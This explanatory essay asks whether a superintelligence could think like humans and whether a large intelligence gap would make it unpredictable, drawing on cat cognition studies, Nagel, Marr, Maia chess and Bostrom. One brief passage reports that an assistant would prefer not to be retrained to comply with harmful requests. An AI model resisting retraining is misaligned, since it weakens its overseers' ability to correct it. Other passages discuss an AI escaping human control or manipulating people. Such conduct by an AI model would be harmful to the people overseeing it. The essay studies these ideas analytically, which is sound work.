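# Whether AI systems could think like humans, and whether a large intelligence gap makes them impossible to predict

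## The argument from cats, and what "thinking like a human" can mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. People disagree about whether one could think like a human and whether humans could predict its behaviour, and they often argue about both questions at once. Some people point out that a human cannot think like a cat. They argue that a superintelligence would be as far above humans as humans are above cats, so it could not think like a human and nobody could predict what it would do. Others answer that language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned from human writing and already reason in ways people recognise.

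The cat version has no canonical text. It circulates in conversation and informal posts, and the animal varies. *AGI Analogies* (2018), a blog post, imagines two cats that have agreed to sit still. A person with a laser pointer immediately makes them break the agreement, and the cats do not recognize this as an attack because no cat would think of building a laser to move another cat. The post suggests that a future AI might be smarter than people by as wide a margin as people are smarter than cats. A forum post, *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, relays a speaker's version in which a dog might expect its owner to bite it to death but could not conceive of a human's other methods. Both stories are about the less intelligent party's inability to foresee what the smarter one will do. Neither includes the claim that the smarter party cannot think like the duller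 one, which people add when discussing whether an AI could be human-like.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes this reply more carefully. Drawing on experience with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, it calls AI assistants "astonishingly human-like". Besides writing fluently, they sometimes appear frustrated or panicked, and then make the kinds of mistakes that frustrated or panicked people make. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, describes how Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

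### The argument in steps

With its unspoken premises filled in, the cat argument looks like this:

1. A human cannot think like a cat.
2. What prevents it is the gap in intelligence between humans and cats.
3. The gap between a superintelligence and humans would be at least as large.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could not think like a human. (Call this the likeness conclusion.)
5. One agent can foresee what another will do only if the two think alike.
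6. Therefore humans could not foresee what a superintelligence would do. (Call this the prediction conclusion.)

In conversation, people usually state only the fact about cats, the size of the gap and the two conclusions. The argument depends mostly on the premises they leave out. The conclusion that an AI would not think like a human assumes that intelligence is what keeps humans from thinking like cats, rather than, say, a different body or different senses. If something else is responsible, the comparison may not apply to an AI.

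The premise that predicting an agent requires thinking like it has a more serious problem, because the laser pointer example refutes it. The trick works only because the person knows what the cat will do when the dot moves. If humans cannot think like cats, which is the argument's opening premise, then the person is predicting the cat without thinking like it.

A defender can repair the argument by narrowing it to the claim that a less capable agent cannot foresee what a more capable one will do. The stories about the laser and the dog illustrate this claim, which is close to what writers on AI call Vinge's principle, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain without being as capable there. But the narrower claim no longer links whether an AI is predictable to whether it thinks like a human. A chess beginner cannot name a grandmaster's next move even though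 both think like humans. A superintelligence that thinks in a thoroughly human way might surprise people in the same way, and a quite alien one might still be predictable in some respects, as cats are to us.

The likeness half of the argument is about a more capable agent failing to think like a less capable one, while the prediction half is about a less capable agent failing to anticipate a more capable one. Evidence that lasers baffle cats therefore doesn't show that humans cannot think like cats.

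The reply from language models also has a gap, because it describes existing systems and the argument concerns one that does not exist. Marks and colleagues make a more modest claim than the cat argument about likeness and prediction. They hold that treating the assistant as a character with a psychology helps predict what it will do. For example, someone who knows that Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests can guess that it would also prefer not to be retrained to comply with them. On this view, likeness is one useful way to predict an AI's behavior, and there may be others.

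*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns equally against assuming that an AI works like a human and assuming that it works like a stereotypical machine. It recommends looking at how developers make the system and how it behaves.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of connections with adjustable numerical strengths. Given a stretch of text, it estimates the probability of each possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of mostly human-written documents and adjust the connections to improve its predictions.

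Predicting text well takes more than knowing which words tend to follow which. Marks and colleagues give the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. Continuing it correctly requires something that does the job of long multiplication. In their other example, a story has Linda ask David to recommend her for a position he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. So after pretraining, a network can continue text in the manner of many people, real and fictional.

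Developers next train the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting it so that the assistant's turns become helpful and accurate. The resulting character is a persona, distinct from the network that produces it. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to speak of the persona's beliefs and goals, as one would with a character in a novel, but they are much warier of attributing beliefs and goals to the network. They leave open whether the persona accounts for everything an assistant does.

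Much of the later training is reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, some procedure scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, mentions two sources of such scores, the correct answers to computer-generated mathematics problems and another AI model's judgment of whether a response is good. The first kind of score doesn't depend on whether a human would have solved the problem that way. Reinforcement learning can also work without human data. Marks and colleagues point to networks that began with random connections and reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go without training on human games. A language model has already been shaped by human text when reinforcement learning begins, and how far the training can move it away from that text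 is an open question.

Many current models also write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text often looks like a person working through a problem. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating human step-by-step thinking is itself reasoning, because the imitation can produce new information. This leaves open whether the reasoning is human-like. The paper starts from the apparent resemblance and does not set out to contrast the two kinds of reasoning, but it does mention one difference. People learn to check their steps, often under questioning from others, whereas a model usually presents its whole chain of thought before a user can correct it, and one wrong step can spoil the result.

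### What would have to be alike

A system could match human thinking in several ways. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a scheme for describing anything that processes information, and it helps to put these ways in order.

Marr's example is a supermarket cash register, which he describes at three levels. The most abstract, computational theory, covers what the register does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because it fits what shoppers expect of a bill. The order of the goods should not change the total, and buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing. Marr showed that expectations like these define addition uniquely. The second level, representation and algorithm, covers the form in which the register holds numbers (decimal, binary, even Roman) and the procedure it uses to add them. The third, hardware implementation, covers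 the physical parts that carry out that procedure.

He stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. A child who adds from right to left, carrying when necessary, may use the same algorithm as the register, though they are physically nothing alike. Two programmers once built a machine out of wooden Tinkertoys that plays tic-tac-toe by the standard unbeatable method. Most tasks can also be done by many different algorithms.

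Nobody in the exchange about cats claims that computer chips resemble neurons, but hardware does have some bearing on the steps a system uses to think. Connections are easier to make in a brain, where they can grow in three dimensions, than in conventional electronics. This favours parallel processing in brains and serial processing in machines. It is a weak reason to expect some difference in method, because a program written to run in parallel can always be rewritten to run in series.

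This leaves four kinds of likeness, and one ability that people easily mistake for likeness.

| Sense | What it requires | Place in Marr's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | The system gives the results a human would give | What the system computes |
| Same errors and effort | It fails where people fail, in the ways they fail, and finds hard what they find hard | Behaviour that gives evidence about the algorithm |
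| Same steps | It goes through similar representations and procedures on the way | The algorithm itself |
| Same motives | Its reasoning serves ends that humans have | No exact place; nearest to the "why" at the top level |
| Modelling human thought | It can predict or imitate human thinking, by whatever means | Human behaviour is what the system computes |

Errors have their own row because they help show which method a system uses. Two working methods agree whenever they both succeed, but Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He had learned this from his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio designed a procedure for matching the images from two eyes, but experiments on human perception showed that the brain does not use it. A second procedure for the same computation fitted the evidence much better.

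In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to AI and recommend using psychologists' tools, including the study of systematic errors, to work out what goes on inside a model. They also show that a model's errors can be very unlike a person's. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. People do not find 30 things much easier to count than 29. The likely explanation is that 30 appears more often in text, which strongly affects a network that learned by predicting text. Models that perform better do not necessarily make more human-like errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), frontier models that beat the human participants matched their responses less closely than a much weaker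 model did.

The scheme does not account well for motives. We can explain why a cash register adds, but the reason belongs to shopkeepers and their customers, not to the register. Likewise, what designers wanted from an AI system is separate from what the system itself pursues, if it pursues anything.

Modelling a mind is different from resembling it. The person with the laser pointer can predict cats fairly well without thinking like one, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, an actress could learn to predict every drunk in a bar while staying sober. A system can also do both, as humans often do when they imagine themselves in someone else's place, but an accurate model of a mind isn't enough to show that the system resembles it.

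### A calculator, an odd method and two ways of playing chess

A pocket calculator gives 9,716 for 347 × 28, as a careful person does. It may even share some of the person's steps. Marr notes that pocket calculators on the whole work directly in decimal, though this takes extra circuitry, and that cash registers usually add the way schoolchildren do, least significant digit first, with carrying. But the calculator lacks the human pattern of error and effort, since it does not tire over long numbers or drop a carry from fatigue. The senses of "thinking like a human" therefore cannot be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. A system can share a procedure with people without sharing their mistakes, because many human mistakes come from lapses of memory and attention while carrying out the procedure.

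Suppose a woman works out the same product by multiplying 347 by 30, which makes 10,410, and subtracting twice 347. She also gets 9,716. She may forget the subtraction and answer 10,410, while someone who works in columns and drops the first carry will answer 9,666. Her steps and typical errors differ from those of most people who learned the column method, yet no one would say she does not think like a human. Humans do not all follow the same steps, so requiring an AI to follow *the* human steps is too strict. The fair test is whether its steps fall within the range that people show, though for many kinds of reasoning nobody has mapped that range well.

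Chess is a real case with a great deal of data. Engines such as Stockfish are built to win, and they play far better than any person. They also find their moves differently from people. *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, from the same book's website, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov. Maia uses the kind of neural network that powers superhuman engines, but its makers trained it to predict the move a human would play.

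*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia and compared it with two other chess programs. The test gave each program positions from real online games and measured how often it chose the move the human had played. Versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Leela, which learns by playing against itself, reached 46% at best. The researchers trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games between players of similar rating, and the best version matched 52.9%. Each version was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from, a pattern neither of the other engines showed. Maia also predicted serious blunders better than Leela did.

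The same experiments found that weakening Stockfish, a superhuman chess program, did not make it play more like a weak human, contrary to a common assumption. They weakened it as chess sites do, by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. This made Stockfish easier to beat, but of the Stockfish versions tested, the strongest was the best at predicting the moves of even fairly weak humans, although it plays far better than they do.

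Of the three programs, Maia gives the most human answers and, up to a point, makes the most human errors. It has common human biases, according to the project's site, Maia Chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked some of these by comparing Maia with Leela, with mixed results. Maia favours captures and checks, as people do, but shows no sign of the human reluctance to move pieces backwards.

Maia's steps look less human than its moves. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions. It chooses a move directly from the position and the recent history of the game, without exploring what might follow. Human players sometimes look ahead, yet when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of look-ahead search, Maia matched human moves less often, by 5 to 10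 percentage points. The players Maia copies are trying to win, but nothing in its training rewarded winning, so Stockfish is closer to human players in motive, even though its moves are less human.

Maia is a useful check on the reply from language models because we know where its likeness to human players came from. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes how readily people take similarity in language as evidence of similarity in cognition, since language is one of the main ways thought becomes visible. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the cognitive scientists van Rooij and Guest call current AI systems "decoys" because researchers may similarly mistake success at a task for human-like thinking. The systems can still have learned some internal structure, and Maia has plainly learned a good deal about human chess. But matching players' moves is not enough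 on its own to establish that what Maia has learned resembles what goes on in a player's mind.

Maia also bears on the premise that an intelligence gap is what prevents an AI from being like humans. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one network design both to match human moves and to play as strongly as possible. The newest Maia uses this design and matches 57.1% of human moves, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, on the same test. In Leela, the design added more than 100 points of playing strength on the Elo rating scale, where a major engine release rarely adds 50, and the improved engine went on to beat Stockfish in leading computer tournaments. The program that plays like people and the one that plays far better than them differ mainly in what they were trained to do. However, they are still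 two networks, and neither is both superhuman at chess and human in its style of play.

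## Why humans cannot think like cats, and whether the reason carries over to AI

The cat argument assumes that humans cannot think like cats because of the gap in intelligence. A well-known philosophical argument that humans cannot get inside an animal's mind rests on a different reason.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974) argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* that consciousness is hard to explain in physical terms. He defined an organism as conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He chose bats because almost everyone accepts that they have experiences, yet they perceive the world mainly in a way that is foreign to us. Most bats send out rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of objects, in about as much detail as vision gives us. No human sense works this way, and Nagel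 sees no reason to suppose that echolocation feels like anything we can imagine.

Someone might imagine having webbed arms and bad eyesight, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel objects that this only tells them what it would be like for *them* to behave as a bat does, whereas he wanted to know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. Imagination draws on one's own experience, and adding to that experience or taking parts away doesn't reveal what the bat's is like.

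We can still understand some of a bat's experience. Bats probably feel pain, hunger and fear, and their sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception. Nagel allows in a footnote that the obstacle is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects with vocal clicks or taps of a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

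Whether one creature can take up another's point of view depends on how similar they are, not how intelligent. Nagel points out that intelligent bats or Martians would have the same difficulty conceiving of being human. The problem even exists between people. Nagel regards the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth as inaccessible to him, and presumably his own as inaccessible to them, though neither need be smarter than the other. Different senses make it harder to take up another's point of view, and cats' senses differ from ours. *Socio-spatial cognition in cats* (Takagi, Chijiiwa and colleagues, 2021) gives a cat's range of hearing as 55 Hz to 79 kHz, compared with 20 Hz to 20 kHz for a person.

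Nagel's barrier doesn't prevent prediction either. He thinks human scientists face no comparable barrier to learning how a bat's nervous system works, and that intelligent bats or Martians "might learn more about the human brain than we ever will". A Martian without vision could understand lightning as a physical event. Nagel also doubts that the mere fact that an organism has experiences implies anything about its behavior.

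If there is anything it is like to be a language model, people have less to go on in imagining it than they do with a bat, which is a fellow mammal. This is as true of a weak chatbot as of a superintelligence. Whether a system could *reason* like a human is a separate question in Nagel's argument. He holds that we could ascribe beliefs, goals and other functional states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing, though he grants that such robots may be impossible. So even if a machine matched human answers, errors, reasoning steps and motives, it would still be an open question whether it experienced anything.

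Part of the difference between humans and cats comes from ability. Someone who sees a red dot cross the carpet knows it is only light, and cannot forget this in order to chase the dot as a cat would. But greater ability doesn't usually rule out simpler methods. For example, an adult who can multiply in her head can still count on her fingers.

### How well people read cats

Researchers have tested how well people understand cats, mostly by asking them to identify what a cat is feeling or doing. People's accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to more than 90%, depending largely on how much they can see and hear.

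In the largest of these studies, *Humans can identify cats’ affective states from subtle facial expressions* (2019), Dawson, Cheal and colleagues showed 6,329 people 20 clips each, about two seconds long, and asked whether the cat was feeling positive or negative. To make the task hard, they muted the clips, masked everything except the cat's face, and left out obvious signals such as open mouths and fully flattened ears. They decided the correct answers mainly by what the cat was doing, counting approaching something as positive, for example, and retreating as negative.

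Participants scored an average of 11.85 out of 20, compared with the 10 expected from guessing. About 13% scored 15 or more, which only about 2% would manage by guessing. Accuracy ranged from 89% on the easiest clip to 17% on the hardest. People who worked with cats, especially in veterinary medicine, did slightly better, but living with cats made no difference.

Meows are hard to interpret as well. In *What's in a Meow?* (2020), Prato-Previde, Cannas and colleagues asked 225 adults to judge from a cat's meow whether it was waiting for food, alone in an unfamiliar place or being brushed. Guessing would be right a third of the time. With the most typical meow of each kind, participants were right 40% of the time about food and 27% of the time about isolation, and the researchers reported no result significantly above chance. Earlier studies had mixed results. In one, people did better than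 chance only with their own cat.

However, the meows do contain the information. Prato-Previde and colleagues note that software can sort them by context with high accuracy, using their acoustic properties. The software detects differences that most listeners miss, even though it has no cat-like body or experience.

People interpret cats' behavior best when they can both see and hear them. De Mouzon, Di Stasi and Leboucher (2023) played 630 people 24 clips of cats that were content, discontented, asking for food or attention, or behaving as predators. Participants identified 92% of the clips correctly with both picture and sound, 87% with picture alone and 72% with sound alone. Guessing among the four categories would give about 25%.

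Discontented cats were the hardest to identify, at 72%, and another study found a similar weakness. In *Do you speak cat?* (2025), 368 Australian adults watched videos of people playing with cats, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of five experts. Participants misread about one in four cats that showed obvious displeasure, such as hissing or trying to escape. With subtler signs, such as freezing, they were right 48.7% of the time, according to *Cats hard to read* (2025), a University of Adelaide press release about the study. The release's comparison to a coin toss is loose, because participants could also answer "I'm unsure," which the researchers counted as wrong.

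Although humans are much more intelligent than cats, they read only cats' plain behaviour well and do poorly with small signals. We should therefore be cautious about assuming that a superintelligence would understand people just because it was smarter, since it would also need good information about them. However, these tests ask people to name a cat's state, and predicting its behaviour can be easier. A person can predict that a cat will chase the dot from a laser pointer just by knowing that cats chase small moving things.

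### What cats anticipate about people

Cats also know something about the people they live with. Takagi and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which cats distinguished their owner's voice from a stranger's and expected to see their owner's face when they heard their owner's voice. In their own study, the researchers tested whether cats keep track of where their owner is when the owner is out of sight.

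The experiment tested 50 cats, each alone in a familiar room at home or in a cat café. One loudspeaker stood just outside the room and another inside, at least four metres from the first. The outside speaker played the owner calling the cat's name five times, with 2.5 seconds between calls. A sixth call then came from one of the two speakers, in either the owner's voice or a stranger's. If the cat was using the voice to track where its owner was, hearing the owner from the inside speaker should have surprised it, because nobody could have moved that far in the time between calls.

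Eight raters watched videos of the cats and scored their surprise from 0 to 4. In the videos, a plain tone replaced the final call, so the raters could not tell whose voice the cat had heard. The cats seemed most surprised when their owner had apparently teleported.

The researchers repeated the test with a familiar cat's meows and with electronic sounds, and neither produced the same pattern. With electronic sounds, the cats reacted to a new location whether or not the sound had changed, which suggests they were simply alert to something new. Takagi and colleagues conclude that cats mentally map their owner's position, but acknowledge that the cats may have been reacting to the owner's absence from the old place rather than the owner's presence in the new one. The effect appeared in the ratings but not in a second measure, how quickly the cats looked toward the inside speaker.

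The evidence on emotions is more mixed. *Emotion Recognition in Cats* (Quaranta, d'Ingeo and colleagues, 2020) found that cats combine sight and sound to recognise human emotions and seem to adjust their behaviour accordingly. Other experiments found only small changes in behaviour. In one, described in *Relationship between asymmetric nostril use and human emotional odours in cats* (2023), cats spent longer with their owners when the owners looked happy than when they looked angry. Dogs are more likely than cats to adjust their behaviour to a person's response, according to *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* (2024).

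We cannot compare these results directly with the human scores, because researchers asked people to name feelings but could only watch how cats reacted. Still, although cats are much less intelligent than humans, they can predict some things about us, such as where their owner is and whose face goes with a voice. But none of these experiments suggests that a cat could work out why its owner leaves the house every morning.

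### Why one explanation cannot support both conclusions

According to the cat argument, an AI could not model humans, just as humans cannot model cats, and humans could not predict an AI, just as cats cannot predict humans. The supposed reason for both failures is the gap in intelligence.

Suppose instead that differences in body and senses separate humans from cats. Like Nagel's barrier, this one works in both directions, but it only prevents shared experience. A defender of the cat argument could claim on this basis that an AI would not share human experience, but that would not settle whether the AI could reason like a human or whether humans could predict it.

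If intelligence is what matters, a cat cannot follow many human plans because it lacks the abilities they require. This gives some support to the claim that humans couldn't predict a much more intelligent AI. But humans have the abilities that a cat's plans require, which suggests they should be able to model cats. Where they do badly, the cause is probably a lack of information or practice. The people tested had only two seconds of a cat's face or a single meow to go on, and people who work with cats read their faces somewhat better than people who just own them. An AI's greater intelligence is therefore no reason to expect it to fail at understanding humans.

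A defender could argue that an AI would be unlike us because its body and senses differ from ours, and that we could not predict it because it is more intelligent. These claims are consistent, but each needs its own evidence. This position also allows for an AI that models humans well while humans model it badly, just as the person with the laser pointer models the cats better than they model the person.

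### A record of human thought, and theories people can share

Cats leave no record of their thinking that people could learn from, so people have to study them from the outside. Language models, by contrast, learn from text in which people explain themselves, argue, plan and make excuses. If children grew up learning from a vast record of cat reasoning, it would be much less obvious that humans cannot think like cats.

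This weakens the case that an AI could not think like a human, but only for systems that learn from human text. A superintelligence could come from another kind of training, just as some game-playing networks were trained without any human games. Learning to predict human writing requires modelling people, but that does not establish that the system thinks as they do.

Text also leaves things out. Nagel thinks that better concepts could let us explain much more of the structure of sight to a person blind from birth, but that the explanation would eventually reach "a blank wall". Descriptions of hunger or a sprained ankle may have similar limits for a system without a body.

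The written record contains a great deal about people, which an AI could use to predict them. It contains much less about how a future AI would think, so it is less help to humans trying to predict one.

Humans, unlike cats, can write down what they learn about another mind so that other people can use and correct it. Veterinary staff may owe some of their skill at reading cats to such shared knowledge, though Dawson and colleagues also suggest that they may be more attuned to animals or get more practice. Nagel's example of a Martian who can understand lightning without being able to see it shows why theories help. People do not need to think like an AI to predict it if they can learn enough about how it works and behaves.

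For example, Takagi and colleagues correctly predicted that cats would be surprised to hear their owner's voice from the wrong place. They expected the same reaction to a familiar cat's meow, but the cats reacted most when a different cat's meow came from the new place. The researchers listed four possible reasons, one of which was that adult cats direct meows at people and not at other cats, so a meow may have been the wrong sound to use. Other researchers can now test that explanation, whereas cats have no way to test their expectations about us like this.

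Sharing knowledge doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *Do you speak cat?*, half the participants watched a two-and-a-half-minute training video on how cats behave during play. The video slightly improved their overall performance but made them worse at recognising subtle signs of displeasure. Cats are also easier to study in one respect than a superintelligence would be, because a cat doesn't work out what an experiment is for. If human understanding has a limit, people may be unable to grasp some facts about a superintelligence, however much theory they share.

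### What the cat does not know it is missing

A defender can accept all this and reply that a cat doesn't know what it is failing to foresee. As far as it can tell, it predicts its owner quite well, because breakfast arrives in the morning and the expected person comes through the door. Even a thousand such successes would give it no reason to expect the laser pointer. Humans who correctly predict what AI systems do in familiar situations may also be unaware of what they are failing to foresee.

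*AGI Analogies* illustrates this with a laser pointer. A cat that wanted another cat to break its promise to sit still might try to tempt it across the room. A human could use a laser pointer, which is a different kind of method rather than a better version of the cat's. People often picture an AI trying to escape human control as a very persuasive human, which may be like a cat preparing to resist temptation. The paper argues that even the word "defend" limits our thinking, because it makes us look for things that would feel like an attack. Nobody can give a direct example of a method that humans could not think of, because a human would have thought of it.

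Research on cats includes real examples of the same problem. To record cats alone in an unfamiliar place, Prato-Previde and colleagues had each owner put their cat in its carrier, following the usual routine for a trip, and take it to a strange room. After half an hour, the owner left the cat alone for five minutes with a microphone on its collar. The cats were used to travelling, but they could not have anticipated that this trip was for a study of how well strangers online understand meows.

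The cats in Takagi and colleagues' study seem to have expected, correctly, that their owner could not be in two places at once, and the experimenters used that expectation to fool them. Unlike the cats in the laser pointer story, which never recognise an attack, these cats reacted as if something was wrong. A less capable agent can sometimes notice that its expectations have failed, even if it cannot understand why.

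The story of the cats and the laser pointer gives good reason to doubt that people have thought of everything a superintelligence might do, even if their predictions have been right so far. But it doesn't show that people could predict nothing about one. The cats could not have foreseen the laser pointer, but if they had known that the person wanted them to move and was good at getting cats to do things, they would have had reason to expect to end up somewhere else.

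*AGI Analogies* itself relies on predicting an AI's behavior from its aims. It concludes that we probably cannot control a superintelligence but could in principle build one whose aims match ours. This would be reassuring only if knowing an AI's aims helped us predict what it would do.

Another example in *AGI Analogies* suggests that this kind of blindness doesn't require a large intelligence gap. Humans feed, house and protect cows because they taste good, and nobody thinks to defend against a hamburger. One party can influence another in a way that the other never thinks to resist, even when the first is less intelligent or has no plan. A large advantage in intelligence could still make the problem much worse.

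Unlike cats, humans can recognise this limitation. Nagel argues that we can have reason to believe in facts we cannot state or understand. Similarly, people can suspect that a superintelligence would have methods they cannot imagine, and can restrict its access to the world or decide not to build it without knowing what those methods are. *AGI Analogies* gives a pessimistic view of defences, on the grounds that a superintelligence could manipulate people as easily as people manipulate cats. The laser pointer example illustrates what such a large gap would be like, but it isn't evidence that one could exist between an AI and humans.

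## How large an intelligence gap can be, and whether it is a difference in kind

The cat argument also assumes that a superintelligence would be at least as far above humans as humans are above cats. People who say this rarely explain what kind of gap they mean. An AI could be ahead because it thinks faster, because there are many copies of it, or because it has thoughts that humans cannot have. Each has different consequences for whether the AI would resemble us and whether we could predict it.

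### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes Bostrom's figures. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

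A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many general domains. It does best on problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would take a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once might find it only a little sooner than one person at normal speed.

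A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human, and the quality of its thinking is vastly higher. It could do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals.

The cat argument depends on a difference in the quality of intelligence, because a cat whose brain ran a million times faster would still not understand a mortgage, and neither would a million cats. A speed superintelligence could be an accurate emulation of a person, run much faster. It could be enormously more capable than any person and still share the reasoning, mistakes and motives of the person it copied. A large gap therefore doesn't necessarily make an AI think differently from us, though it could leave us unable to keep up. At a million times human speed, the emulation would have almost two years to think for every minute that passed for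 us.

Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. For example, an emulation that could do a thousand years of thinking in a day might design a better kind of mind. Wilks (2019) finds this odd, because processors had become much faster without improving the quality of AI. That objection looks weaker now that language models have become more capable, partly because developers used far more computation to train them. It also overlooks what a very fast mind could invent, which is part of Bostrom's point. Still, nobody has shown that enough speed always leads to better thinking.

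### Yudkowsky's scale

In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says people usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. He prefers a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and a long stretch to the right of Einstein. The two humans are next to each other because their brains have almost the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments.

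When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. They may have been measuring different things, since Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, while Einstein stands out most for his achievements. Brain design is a poor guide to achievement, since chimpanzees also have the three structures on Yudkowsky's list. But Hofstadter's version is no more reassuring about AI, because if minor adjustments to a brain can produce an Einstein, modest improvements to an AI might also make it far more capable.

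Yudkowsky's examples of minds far more intelligent than humans come from science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is how badly human brains do some tasks. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even with trillions of synapses firing. He argues that human brains are adapted for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, so it is remarkable that anyone can use one for physics. Bostrom similarly suggests that humans are probably the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation. We were the first to start one, which did not require us to be especially well suited to it.

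Hardware gives another reason to think that intelligence could exceed ours. The guide *Superintelligence 5* cites Bostrom's estimates that digital components could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. An AI's hardware also doesn't have to fit inside a skull, and its developers could copy and edit the software. These advantages bear most directly on speed and numbers. As the guide acknowledges, it is much less clear what it would mean for someone's thinking to be ten times better.

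There is good reason to think that minds much better than ours are possible. However, Yudkowsky's diagram has no units, and nobody has measured the gap in intelligence between a cat and a person in a way that would let us identify an equal gap above Einstein.

### The objection that no single scale exists

Some critics think the size of an intelligence gap cannot be measured. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a cat and a gorilla. He says there is no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than we are at many other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to produce new kinds of thinking,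 just as engineers produced a new kind of flying when they bolted propellers to fixed wings.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. To turn this into one number, someone would have to sort all possible goals and environments into types, weight each type, and combine the scores. Different reasonable methods might give the same system very different scores. IQ tests don't solve the problem. Language models already score above the human average on them, but a machine's score may not predict its other abilities the way a person's does.

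Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest describing an intelligence as more familiar or more strange, depending on how much it thinks like us. An outwardly familiar system acts as we do on tasks that require intelligence, and an inwardly familiar one does so using the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but even octopuses have to find food and mates, as we do. AI doesn't, so they consider it the strangest intelligence people have encountered so far.

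Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the example of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Researchers can change a photograph in a way that no person would notice but that makes a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Critics took the errors as proof that classifiers don't really recognise anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. On their view, a single absurd mistake or excellent result is weak evidence of how capable a system is overall.

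How strange an AI is can therefore vary separately from how capable it is. An image classifier is strange even though it isn't far more capable than we are, and a fast brain emulation would far exceed our abilities while still thinking like a human. The way developers build an AI would be a better reason to expect it to be unlike us than the size of the gap, which is the reason the cat argument gives.

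### What survives if an AI is uneven

Some comparisons of intelligence are valid even without a single correct scale. Suppose a person scores 60 on each of 12 kinds of task, while an AI scores 95 on ten of them and 20 on the other two. The AI has the higher weighted average unless those two tasks count for more than about 47% of the total. Most choices of weights therefore give the same answer, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that none is uniquely correct. If the AI scored higher on all 12 tasks, it would have the higher average under any weights. A very strange AI can also be compared with people in particular respects. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that some existing approaches allow for a radically non-human AI while comparing it with humans on abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning.

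The gap between humans and cats is uneven too. Cats hear much higher sounds than we do and are better at catching mice, yet people decide where cats live and whether they have kittens. People have this power because they are better at tasks such as planning and making tools. Kelly may be right that no single AI will do everything better than us, but an AI could have weaknesses and still have as much power over humans as humans have over cats.

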